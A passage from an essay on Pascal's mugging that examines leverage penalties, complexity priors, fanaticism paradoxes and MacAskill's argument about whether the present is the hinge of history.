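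A penalty on leverage alone gives absurd results for bystanders. Suppose ten people in the street overhear the offer. They have no power over the outcome, so the penalty would not stop them from believing the mugger. They would urge his target to pay on the same evidence she found worthless, but if one of them decided to pay instead, he would stop believing too. The counting argument can avoid this result. If the offer is genuine, the bystanders are also in an extraordinary position, because out of X people they happen to be standing next to the one who decides. Their prior should be about 10/X, and the mugger's claim to be the Matrix Lord deserves similar doubt.

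A lottery example shows why everyone present should roughly agree on how likely such a claim is to be true. Suppose one person on a planet of 10 billion wins the lottery, and an official visits her to check her identity card. Thieves posing as officials visit one resident in a million, so there are 10,000 false visits and one real one. Anyone who gets a visit should think it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine, and so should a neighbour who sees it. On a planet with 1,000 times as many people, one winner and the same rate of false visits, the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

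Belief falls as 1/X in this example because the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the population while the number of winners stays at one. Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption about enormous worlds: he expects almost everyone in them who believes they can help 3↑↑↑3 people to be hallucinating. But if the extra people in a mugger's story never meet muggers or imagine that they do, they don't add false alarms. The remaining doubt then depends on how distinctive the target's experience is.

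The calculation also assumes that a world doesn't become more probable just because it contains more people. If probability rose in proportion to population, the increase would cancel the penalty. One commenter on the 2007 post pointed out that building Hanson's idea into the prior means accepting the Doomsday Argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that there probably won't be many people after us.

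The essayist Gwern raises two further objections in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. The first is that if the chance of affecting X people is 1/X, we should start by believing that humanity has perhaps one chance in a trillion of doing anything about global warming, since trillions of people may live with the results. This treats humanity as a single decision-maker. If 8 billion people share the decision and a trillion people, including them, live with the outcome, about one person in 125 belongs to the generation that decides, so being in that generation isn't very improbable.

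Gwern's other, stronger objection is that in an infinite universe, everyone could affect X people. Suppose the inhabitants are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and person 1 controls persons 11 to 20, person 2 controls persons 21 to 30, and the pattern continues forever. Everyone then controls ten others, and nobody has more than one controller. This would be impossible with a finite population, because there wouldn't be enough people to control. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity may be the problem. Gwern replies that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on whether cosmologists currently believe the universe is infinite.

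### Paperclips, pigs and giant minds

Hanson's argument compares people with other people, so it is less useful to an agent that cares about something else. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. If the AI gives the threat even a 10⁻¹² chance of being credible, it will hand them over. Because paperclips don't reason, the AI can't argue that it was much more likely to be one of the threatened paperclips.

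Yudkowsky's version of the argument can count causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, instead of people. In any finite network, a randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/X chance of being in a unique position to affect X others. This bound still holds when the others are paperclips, but it gives an AI little reason to doubt a claim that it can affect a huge number of them. An AI that notices itself thinking knows that it isn't a paperclip, and this removes the improbability added by counting paperclips among the things it might have been.

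Commenters on the 2007 post found similar gaps in the counting argument, using examples closer to what humans value. The mugger could threaten to fill a factory farm with more pigs than the number of people he first threatened to kill. He could also threaten to destroy one giant mind, which adds only one to the population but whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Bostrom's mugger avoids the counting argument too, because he promises the happy days to Pascal himself. One commenter concluded that the argument works only if whatever gives an outcome moral weight is also what people count when they ask who they might have been. That is roughly true of claims about future human lives, so the paperclip objection matters less to those claims than to the design of an AI with arbitrary goals.

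### The cost of locating oneself

The leverage penalty might be a form of complexity penalty. Wei Dai, another commenter on the 2007 post, proposed measuring a person's complexity as the number of bits needed to describe their universe plus the number needed to locate them within it. Singling out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, and singling out one of X people takes log₂X bits. If the prior halves with each bit, locating one person among X lowers it by a factor of X. On this reading, the leverage penalty needs no separate assumption, because it follows from applying Occam's razor to a person's location as well as to the laws of physics.

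Dai originally used this factor to discount how much each person matters. Yudkowsky asked whether his value would shrink as the universe expanded, and whether it would rise if he put a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai accepted both conclusions but said they would make little difference to decisions, because expansion would lower everyone's value equally and the arrow would also make Yudkowsky's neighbours easier to find. Applying the factor to probability instead can avoid these odd conclusions about people's worth.

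The arrow is still a problem for this reading, because conspicuous people have short addresses. "The person whom the Matrix Lord asked for five dollars" is a short description no matter how many people exist. Another commenter imagined a mugger who promises to tell all his simulated victims that they are victims. His target has received no such message, so she can't be one of them, and a short program could describe the whole scenario. Her address takes a few bits instead of log₂X, and the 1/X penalty disappears. To keep the penalty, we would have to give everyone in a world an equal share of its probability, however easy they are to describe. That is the random draw from Hanson's argument, so the appeal to Occam's razor still depends on it.

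Yudkowsky asked whether any possible reality would make the combined penalty literally true. He imagined that every universe a program can describe exists, and that each has an amount of "magical reality fluid" that halves with each extra bit in its program. A universe with X causal nodes divides its fluid among them, so each node gets a 1/X share. He chose a silly name to avoid mistaking his confusion for a solution. The picture shows that the two penalties are consistent, though it is hardly evidence that either is true. Yudkowsky later described the whole problem as "wide-open".

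### Does 1/X have a special claim?

Gwern defends a prior that falls as 1/X, where X is the size of the promised reward, by arguing that muggers could exploit the alternatives. If belief falls more slowly than the reward grows, a mugger can keep raising his offer until his target accepts. If belief falls faster, he can divide a large offer into many small ones. Suppose Pascal thinks a promise of one happy day has a 1 in 100 chance of being kept, and his belief falls as 1/X². A promise of 100 days for a dollar then has a one in a million chance, so its expected value is 0.0001 days. But 100 separate promises of one day, at a cent each, have a total expected value of one day. Pascal may refuse the first deal and accept the second, although both promise 100 days for a dollar.

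Gwern mistakenly says that a 1/X prior prevents this because the expected values add up to the same amount however the mugger divides the reward. Under a 1/X prior, a promise of 100 days has a 1 in 10,000 chance and is worth 0.01 days, while 100 separate promises of one day each are still worth a full day in total. Yudkowsky's haggler paid a penny for the same reason. Only a fixed probability would give the single and divided offers the same value, but it would also let a mugger win by raising his offer.

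Pascal needs to judge the promises together. A mugger who would lie about one day would probably lie about the other 99, so 100 promises from him amount to a single claim about 100 days. Once Pascal treats them that way, he is safe from divided offers with either 1/X or 1/X², so they give him no reason to prefer one over the other.

Gwern's argument that a 1/X prior limits losses is stronger. Under this prior, a target who is too trusting puts the same excessive value on every offer, however large the promise. Each time a mugger fails to deliver, the target can lower that value, until he stops paying. The mugger can't raise it again by naming a larger number, as he could if belief fell more slowly than 1/X. The target's losses are therefore limited, provided that he waits to see whether each promise is kept before accepting the next.

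Gwern also tentatively suggests that a number's complexity might equal its size after all. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in our notation but a very long one in some other languages, and he thinks the average over all languages might be 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols. A standard reply from the theory of computation, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, is that switching from one universal programming language to another changes Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant. Another language could give a particular number a long description, but even larger numbers would still have short ones. Even if Gwern were right about the average, a description of X bits gives a prior of 1/2ˣ, which falls far faster than the 1/X he set out to defend.

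### Refusing without a steeper prior

Hiller and Hasan think that Pascal can keep his wallet without finding the right formula. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. This is absurdly improbable, but so is the mugger's story, and Pascal has no reason to think it less likely. The mugger drew attention to one remote possibility and left out its opposites, but the possibilities cancel out once Pascal considers both sides.

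This reply resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's original wager, that for every god who rewards belief there might be another who punishes it. Hiller and Hasan don't want people to ignore small probabilities in general. Their Pascal agrees that his car's emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse, and that this is a reason not to drive without a purpose. The emissions could also make the world better, but that is less likely, so the two chances don't cancel.

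Yudkowsky had already rejected exact cancellation. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the probabilities of opposite outcomes would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places, and the mugger's words are bound to be at least slight evidence for one side. Hiller and Hasan answer that his words may count against him, since a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. That gives Pascal a reason to refuse, but it also means the probabilities don't match. A tiny difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 would still outweigh everything else in Pascal's life, so whether he should keep his wallet would depend on which side the difference happened to favour.

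Cancellation is also unreliable when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose paying and refusing each have an endless list of outcomes, and each outcome contributes one expected life. If we pair the first outcome of paying with the first outcome of refusing, and so on, the difference is zero. If we set aside the first outcome of paying and pair its second with the first outcome of refusing, and so on, paying is ahead by one expected life. The many-muggers reply works best when the possibilities are finite and Pascal has no information that favours one side. Hiller and Hasan believe some tiny risks to future people are also offset by opposite possibilities. But an asteroid survey, for example, is much more likely to help people deflect an asteroid than to cause an impact.

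Patrick Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes that people may ignore some outcomes because they are outlandish, whatever their probability. He compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would back away from the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would do the same.

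Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but consistent with our best understanding of the weather, whereas a working spell would force us to abandon our best understanding of the world. Kaczmarek first tried to measure this difference as a possible world's distance from the actual one, averaged over the theories a person finds plausible. But suppose someone gives two theories of physics equal credence, and a machine in his garage would destroy the world under one and do nothing under the other. The world's destruction is so remote under the second theory that its average distance is large, yet ignoring a 50% chance of it would be reckless. Kaczmarek therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if it requires models of the world that together receive very little of a person's credence.

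A rule that rounds all small probabilities down to zero leads to disaster in games of chance, but Kaczmarek's rule doesn't. Gwern describes a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. The friend will bet everything he owns against a penny that a twenty-sided die won't land on 20, and he will soon be ruined. Kaczmarek's rule would not let him ignore that risk, because a die landing on 20 is not outlandish.

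Kaczmarek acknowledges that the rule allows someone to choose the worse of two bets. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally likely to pay off, but one prize is twice as large. Since the rule permits but doesn't require people to ignore outlandish outcomes, they could ignore the larger prize and count only the smaller one. Requiring them to ignore both would remove the inconsistency, but if both bets were free, they would then have no reason to prefer the larger prize.

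Kaczmarek's rule changes decisions, not beliefs, and it isn't a magnitude discount, since it dismisses a spell that would save one person as readily as one that would save a quadrillion. It also gives no protection against large numbers that fit accepted science. Kaczmarek expects any mugger who keeps raising the stakes to end up claiming something fantastic, because one person can do only so much in the world as we understand it. But the claim that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years requires no magic. If a donation had one chance in a trillion of preventing their loss, that chance would be small but not outlandish, and Kaczmarek's rule would not reduce the donation's expected value of 10,000 lives.

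## Can evidence overcome a leverage penalty?

A prior of 1/X stops a mugger from winning by naming a larger number, but it may also stop his target from ever learning that he told the truth. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this problem with a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. His target refuses because she gives the offer a probability of about one in a googolplex. A gap then opens in the sky and shows the mugger at a console with a button that will save everyone he promised to save. People in the next street scream, but the target still won't pay.

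She can believe that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, since a giant hole in the sky is good evidence of that. But to reach even odds that her five dollars will save a googolplex people, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex. Nothing she sees could be that strong, because the chance that her neurons spontaneously rearranged themselves and faked the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. She would still doubt the claim if he moved the planets and observatories confirmed it. Her prior isn't zero, but no experience can convince her that her money will save that many people.

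A few days later, the target is at her job in a physics institute when a colleague shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. She works out that if the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if the present generation destroys itself in a war, so the equations imply that people alive now can affect a googolplex others. She rejects the equations for that reason. Her colleague asks whether the effects of her own actions might happen to cancel out exactly. That is hard to believe, because only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and one person's share of the influence is therefore unlikely to be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion removes only 13 of its googol zeros.

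The physicist's mistake is harder to excuse than her refusal to pay, because nobody is asking her for money and her colleague has the kind of evidence that normally settles questions in physics. She could keep the equations if she became just as certain that nothing anyone does now can affect whether those descendants exist. But then she would be drawing a conclusion about humanity's future from a rule she adopted to deal with muggers.

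### What ordinary experience can supply

The penalty causes much less trouble when the stakes fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky assumes that the galaxies we can reach contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and uses the same figure as a very loose estimate of the centuries of life those galaxies could support. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. Suppose they all share responsibility for that future, and that up to 10 decisions of similar importance can determine how any one life turns out. Hanson's counting argument then gives a prior probability of 10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸, of being in such an influential position. Offsetting each factor of ten takes about 3.32 bits of evidence, so reaching even odds takes about 226 bits.

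A particular sequence of 226 coin tosses is just as improbable, and anyone can learn it by watching the coin for fifteen minutes. People learn that they are early humans just as easily. If only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life include experiences like looking around a room on Earth in a human body, then having such an experience favours being an early human by about 10⁶⁹ to 1. The strength of this evidence depends less on the amount of data than on how rarely anyone else would have the same experience, so the calculation assumes that there aren't vast numbers of simulated people who see the same room.

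Someone might also claim to be one of the 10,000 people who contribute most to a project that saves the future. That adds another factor of 10⁷, or about 23 bits, so anyone who accepts being an early human has already accepted nine tenths of the total improbability, measured in bits. Yudkowsky thinks that the experience of donating to such a project can easily supply the rest. But the last 23 bits may be harder to obtain than the first 226, because the experience shows that someone is a donor without showing that the project will work.

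Overcoming a leverage penalty of one in a googolplex would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human experience could supply. Yudkowsky imagines a brain that receives a megabit per second for a century, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. It would receive about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits of data, each worth at most 40 bits of evidence, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky's own upper limit is much higher, at 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Both limits are far below a googolplex, let alone 3↑↑↑3.

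Probability theory doesn't impose this limit. As one commenter on the post noted, a single observation can have any likelihood ratio. The target could consistently assign only a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance to the sky opening if the mugger is lying, and so believe him as soon as it opens. But people hallucinate. If even one person in a trillion would hallucinate this, seeing it can't raise the odds that the mugger is honest by more than a factor of about a trillion. To overcome the penalty this way, the target would have to be as sure that she wasn't hallucinating as she had been that he was lying.

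### The company of the deluded

A sceptic can reject even the 226 bits by doubting the evidence. Many people wrongly believe that they have a special part in history, so perhaps anyone who believes this should assume that they are deluded too. Yudkowsky objects that nobody could then show that they weren't deluded, because any argument they gave could be another product of the delusion.

Suppose that one in a million people who think they have found a way to prevent a catastrophe are right. An outside test passes 90% of those who are right and 1% of the others. Passing three independent tests has a likelihood ratio of 90³, or 729,000, and raises the probability from one in a million to about 42%. But if someone assumes that a deluded person would also imagine passing the tests, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one in a million, however many tests they pass. Anyone who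 reasons this way should also doubt that they are an early human, which has a prior probability far below one in a million.

It is reasonable to discount evidence that deluded people usually have too. Cranks often feel that they have understood something important, and many have long private arguments for it, but they are much less likely to have a successful replication by an unfriendly laboratory. The low prior is a good reason to look for evidence like such a replication, but a sceptic who decides in advance that it won't count can never learn that the claim is true.

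In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky warns that people who organise their lives around one chance in 10,000 of an enormous reward will almost certainly fail, unless the chance is larger than it seems. His example is Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, who tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant 10%.

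### Paying in proportion to the evidence

For numbers as large as 3↑↑↑3, the target can act on the evidence and pay the mugger while still believing that he is almost certainly lying. Suppose she gives his offer a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3, and that when she woke up she would have put the chance of the sky opening that day at less than one in a billion. Seeing it open then has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion, which raises the offer's probability to at least 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Paying five dollars therefore saves at least a billion lives on average.

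He would have had the same success if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people. With prior odds of 1 to X and evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, the odds become L to X, the probability is L/(L + X), and the expected number of lives saved is

X × L/(L + X).

When X is much smaller than L, this quantity is close to X, so the target believes the claim and cares about every life in it. When X is much larger than L, the quantity is close to L.

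| Lives claimed | Expected lives if the likelihood ratio is 1,000 | Expected lives if the likelihood ratio is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 million | 999 | 999,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 999 million |
| A googolplex | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Under this rule, someone who values all lives equally can reasonably respond the same way to a trillion lives and a googolplex. Better evidence raises the point at which the response levels off. A magnitude discount should produce this pattern, unlike the one in the bird study, where payments were already flat at 2,000 birds.

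A complexity penalty lowers all these figures. For a Matrix Lord story that takes 100 bits to describe, seeing something a billion times likelier if the story is true than if it is false raises the offer's expected value from 10⁻³⁰ lives to only 10⁻²¹, so the target would keep her five dollars. Four independent sights of that strength would together raise it to about a million lives, and she should pay.

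Yudkowsky thought this was better than ignoring a hole in the sky, but he found the reasoning "a bit suspicious" and "overly clever". It made him nervous that someone would watch the sky split open and hand over the money while still thinking the payment had almost no chance of doing any good. The evidence changes what she does, but she remains as sure as any Muggle that the mugger is lying.

Alex Mennen, who replied to Yudkowsky in December 2017, doubted that anyone would be so sure the mugger was lying. In Mennen's thought experiment, the mugger opens the sky and adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely statement is also true. The target later has a chance to bet on that statement. If she is as certain as the penalty requires, the mugger's remark shouldn't affect the odds she accepts. Mennen expects that most people would be cautious but would think they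 had learned something from the remark.

This test has a gap, because a Matrix Lord who lied about the number might still know whether the statement is true. The physicist's case suggests a better version. Suppose someone offers her a bet on whether the next telescope observation will fit her colleague's equations. If she would bet that it will, because the equations have fitted every observation so far, she evidently thinks the theory she says she must reject has a fair chance of being true.

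### Changing the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky thinks that if the sky really opened, he would pay the five dollars and admit that his prior had been wrong. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because evidence favouring a claim by 10¹⁰ to 1 should raise a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only to 10⁻⁹⁰. But misleading evidence that strong should turn up only about once in ten billion tries, so someone who sees it in everyday life has more reason to suspect a mistake in the evidence or the prior than a coincidence. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Karnofsky's bell curve, where the prior and the estimate hardly overlapped.

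The mugger asks his target to imagine the fiery sky, and she admits that seeing it would persuade her. No experience can have a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so he argues that her present probability must be at least about 1 divided by that number. That probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives is still an enormous expected return on five dollars, so he concludes that she should pay him now, without seeing anything.

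Yudkowsky refuses and accepts that this is logically incoherent. His excuse is that people have limited computing power and can't foresee everything their beliefs imply. Suppose a mathematician thinks a theorem has a 50% chance of being true. A friend then shows her a lemma that is probably true and clearly implies the theorem. She now thinks there is a 90% chance that the lemma and the theorem are both true, so to be coherent she has to raise her 50% estimate for the theorem. In the same way, evidence that should almost never occur can show that a prior was miscalculated. But Yudkowsky says the mugger has to produce the evidence and can't just ask his target to imagine it.

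Mennen replied that the analogy supports the mugger. The mathematician changes her mind as soon as she thinks about the lemma, without having to observe anything, so thinking about the sky should be enough too. Coherence requires that

P(claim) ≥ P(evidence) × P(claim, given the evidence).

If the target thinks the sky has a 1 in 10¹² chance of opening, and that the mugger would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, she must already think the chance that he is honest is at least 1 in 10¹⁵. For a promise of a googolplex lives, that is far higher than a 1/X prior allows, and high enough to make her pay.

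She can avoid this conclusion by lowering one of the numbers. Perhaps one in 1,000 is the probability she would assign in her shock, and the evidence would justify a lower one. But to refuse the mugger now, she has to lower it so far that even after the sky opened, she would be almost certain he was lying. She might pay him then, but only by the reasoning that made Yudkowsky nervous. Yudkowsky's policy works for someone who meets muggers one at a time and doesn't think much about hypothetical ones. It doesn't give her a consistent set of beliefs, and he acknowledged that the rule was not fully specified for an AI.

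Mennen concluded that people refuse a mugger because extra lives eventually stop adding much value for them. He thinks almost everyone would choose a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people over a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² and a 90% chance of immediate extinction, even though the gamble has ten times the expected number of lives. This choice doesn't involve an incredible claim, so a magnitude discount can't explain it. The discount can still explain why people doubt a mugger, and a person may have both reasons to refuse.

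In the first reply, Mennen also tried to design a case where the penalty doesn't apply. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord approaches one of them and will kill all the others unless that copy pays five dollars. Since the copies reason alike, you are choosing a policy for all of them, and the policy matters whichever copy he approaches. Readers objected that a world with just as many copies and only ordinary con artists is far more probable, and that a policy of paying would cost the copies in that world a great deal of money.

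In the follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen accepts the objection but points out that similar objections can be added without end. A larger world might contain (3↑↑↑3)² copies, with honest Matrix Lords approaching 3↑↑↑3 of them, which favours paying. An equally large world might contain only con artists, which favours refusing, and a still larger one might contain more Matrix Lords. Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which never settles on 0 or 1. Someone who counts lives without limit therefore can't determine whether paying or refusing is right.

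### What the mugger gains by lying

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also replied in December 2017, would refuse the mugger at first and pay once the sky opened. He thinks that even before the sky opens, the mugger's chance of being a Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex, so he needs a different reason to refuse. His reason is that paying people for naming large numbers would encourage more people to try it, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun. A mugger who has torn open the sky could easily get five dollars some other way, so paying him doesn't encourage imitators.

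One commenter thought this gave too much weight to ordinary con artists. If lives count without limit, the harm con artists do is trivial next to even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people. Mowshowitz replied that people in other worlds, including those the mugger offers to save, may reason as he does, so a bad policy could do damage on the same enormous scale. But the answer depends on whether that damage is larger than the benefit, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the damage.

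The argument about incentives doesn't apply to the physicist, because nobody profits when she believes in dark energy. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He would care much more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if he could check the mathematics behind the numbers, but not if someone designing a pamphlet had picked them. He also thinks people are doing something wrong if calculating a larger impact doesn't make them more excited about an opportunity. That counts against paying only in proportion to the evidence, at least when the number itself has good support.

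When the mugger opens the sky, he also weakens the many-muggers reply. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal discount the mugger's promise if many other possibilities are symmetrical with it, such as a stranger who would reward Pascal for refusing. The mugger may still be lying, but the possibilities are no longer symmetrical, because he has shown some power and the imaginary stranger has shown none.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

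Enormous payoffs cause problems even when nobody doubts the odds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of success by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

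Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a timid theory, it is sometimes worse to accept a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the prize becomes. The remaining theories are non-transitive: they rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on the total value of lives saved is reckless. A leverage penalty changes the probabilities but not that rule.

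Timidity avoids the devil's last trade but has drawbacks of its own. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that when it works, it saves 10,000 lives, except in the 1% of cases where a part fails and it saves only 999. That seems much better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the part fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the part fails. A timid theory may imply that this machine is no better than the original, although each change looked like a clear improvement.

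If a theory is timid because value has an upper limit, events in distant galaxies can also affect what we should do here. Enough happiness there, long ago, would bring the universe so close to the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is not persuaded by the argument, because the general principle behind it also conflicts with recklessness.

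Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't work much better. If we ignore all probabilities below a sharp threshold, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

Reckless theories have a problem with gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless player would give up any prize they had won to play again. Before two such games begin, the player therefore knows that they will prefer the second game to whatever the first one pays, even though the games are identical.

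Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a wonderful society, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They will continue as long as they have any doubt, even as each failure makes them more certain that it is impossible.

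Rejecting recklessness may not be enough. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is correct and handles that uncertainty in the usual way, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on fairly weak further assumptions, even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes the person's choices reckless. They note that this could equally be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

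### Dogmatism as the least bad way out

The Effective Altruism Forum post that defended a 1/N prior treats that prior as a loophole in this paradox. Its author accepts that someone who knew the devil's odds for certain would still have to choose between the three unattractive options. But outside thought experiments, people don't know the odds and can be almost certain from the start that vast offers are false, a position critics call dogmatism.

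The loophole works if the dying person has only the devil's word. Suppose her belief in a promise of N years falls as 1/N. Each trade then offers ten times as many years but is a tenth as credible, and the extra 0.1% risk makes it slightly worse than the ticket she has. She keeps God's ticket without having to limit the value of happy years. But she also refuses the first trade, and refusing would be a terrible mistake if a doctor with good evidence had offered ten more years at the same odds.

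A sensible dogmatist therefore has to respond to evidence. The post favors listening to someone who gives good reasons to think an action has a small but not tiny chance of doing enormous good, and ignoring someone who argues only that the chance can't be ruled out and that the stakes are huge. This seems the right way to treat the mugger before the sky opens, and it lets the physicist accept her colleague's equations if the prior isn't too low.

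A dogmatist who can be persuaded by evidence still faces the paradox once the evidence is strong enough. If God confirmed the devil's odds and the dying person believed him, she would have to make all 50,000 trades to maximize expected value. She can protect herself completely only by refusing to believe any evidence for payoffs that large, and then she is in the Muggle's position. A dogmatist therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough. A lower prior protects better against reckless choices but leads to more mistakes like the physicist's.

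The author assigns a probability of zero to having infinite influence, and no evidence can raise that probability. A commenter objected that we can't be certain of anything, since a powerful demon might be deceiving us about the whole world. The author replied that the zero describes how to make decisions and doesn't mean that infinite influence is inconceivable. But deciding to ignore a claim isn't evidence that it's false, and a magnitude discount requires a reason to doubt the number.

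For stakes the size of the reachable universe, a dogmatist can avoid both the mugging and the Muggle's blindness to evidence. With a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸, a stranger's unsupported story about the fate of the galaxies counts for very little, but 226 bits of good evidence can make it credible. The dogmatist might then act on a fairly small chance of affecting the whole future. Whether that is reckless depends on the strength of the evidence that people alive today have such a chance.

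## Is it improbable that people alive now could shape a vast future?

The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that people alive now could shape a vast future. He wrote that we "live during the hinge of history" because humanity is gaining the power to destroy itself and, if it survives the next few centuries, could spread through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) agreed that civilisation could last for billions of years and that future lives matter, but argued that we are quite unlikely to be living at the hinge.

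Two accounts imply that the most influential time in history is about now. In the "time of perils" account, people have invented weapons that could kill everyone but have not yet learned to control them. In the "value lock-in" account, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, people will soon build an AI far more intelligent than humans, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would determine how civilisation uses the reachable universe.

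### What counts as influence

MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Saving money and recruiting other altruists count as investment, so they don't add to a time's influence. Influence also depends on what people can know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it, that time was pivotal but not influential in this sense.

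He chose the definition to help altruists decide whether to give now or later. Savings that earn 5% a year after inflation grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A donor who waits that long loses very little of a billion-year future, so waiting looks better unless today's opportunities are unusually good. Later donors may also know more. If you have a 60% chance of choosing the right project and your successor has an 80% chance, your successor can expect to do a third more good with the same money.

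### The base-rate argument

Ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. If their descendants settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, with as many people per star, the total is about 10²⁴. MacAskill reasons that your prior chance of being among the million most influential of them, before you consider any other evidence, is one in 10¹⁸. Even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that chance is one in 100 million. He applies the same reasoning to other superlatives, so your prior chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

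People often learn things that were very improbable, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards. But the claim that we live at the most influential time ever is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled it. MacAskill thinks that if a chain of reasoning leads us to this claim, the reasoning has probably gone wrong. Suppose one person in 100 million really is that influential, and arguments wrongly persuade one in 1,000 of the others that they are too. Then 100,000 people are mistaken for each one who is right.

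One reason to expect such mistakes is that current events are more vivid than past or future ones. The Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Another reason is that people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, as MacAskill does, may overstate the danger without meaning to.

Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a well-run trial that only just reaches statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as decisive. He described the arguments for a hinge as informal, with little data or extrapolation of trends behind them. The arguments about AI have more data behind them now than they did in 2020, because AI systems have since reached milestones that forecasters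 in 2022 thought unlikely. Those results are good evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that it would permanently lock in civilisation's values.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) estimated how often people would wrongly think they lived at the hinge. Early Christians, Reformation preachers and people who fought in the world wars might all have thought so. If even one century in 100 would have seemed like the hinge to people living in it, then the fact that ours seems like the hinge has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 only to one in 1,000. He put his own credence between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". He also thought it plausible that 0.1% was enough to justify significant work on the risks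 that would matter most if we did live at the hinge.

### How much does being early explain?

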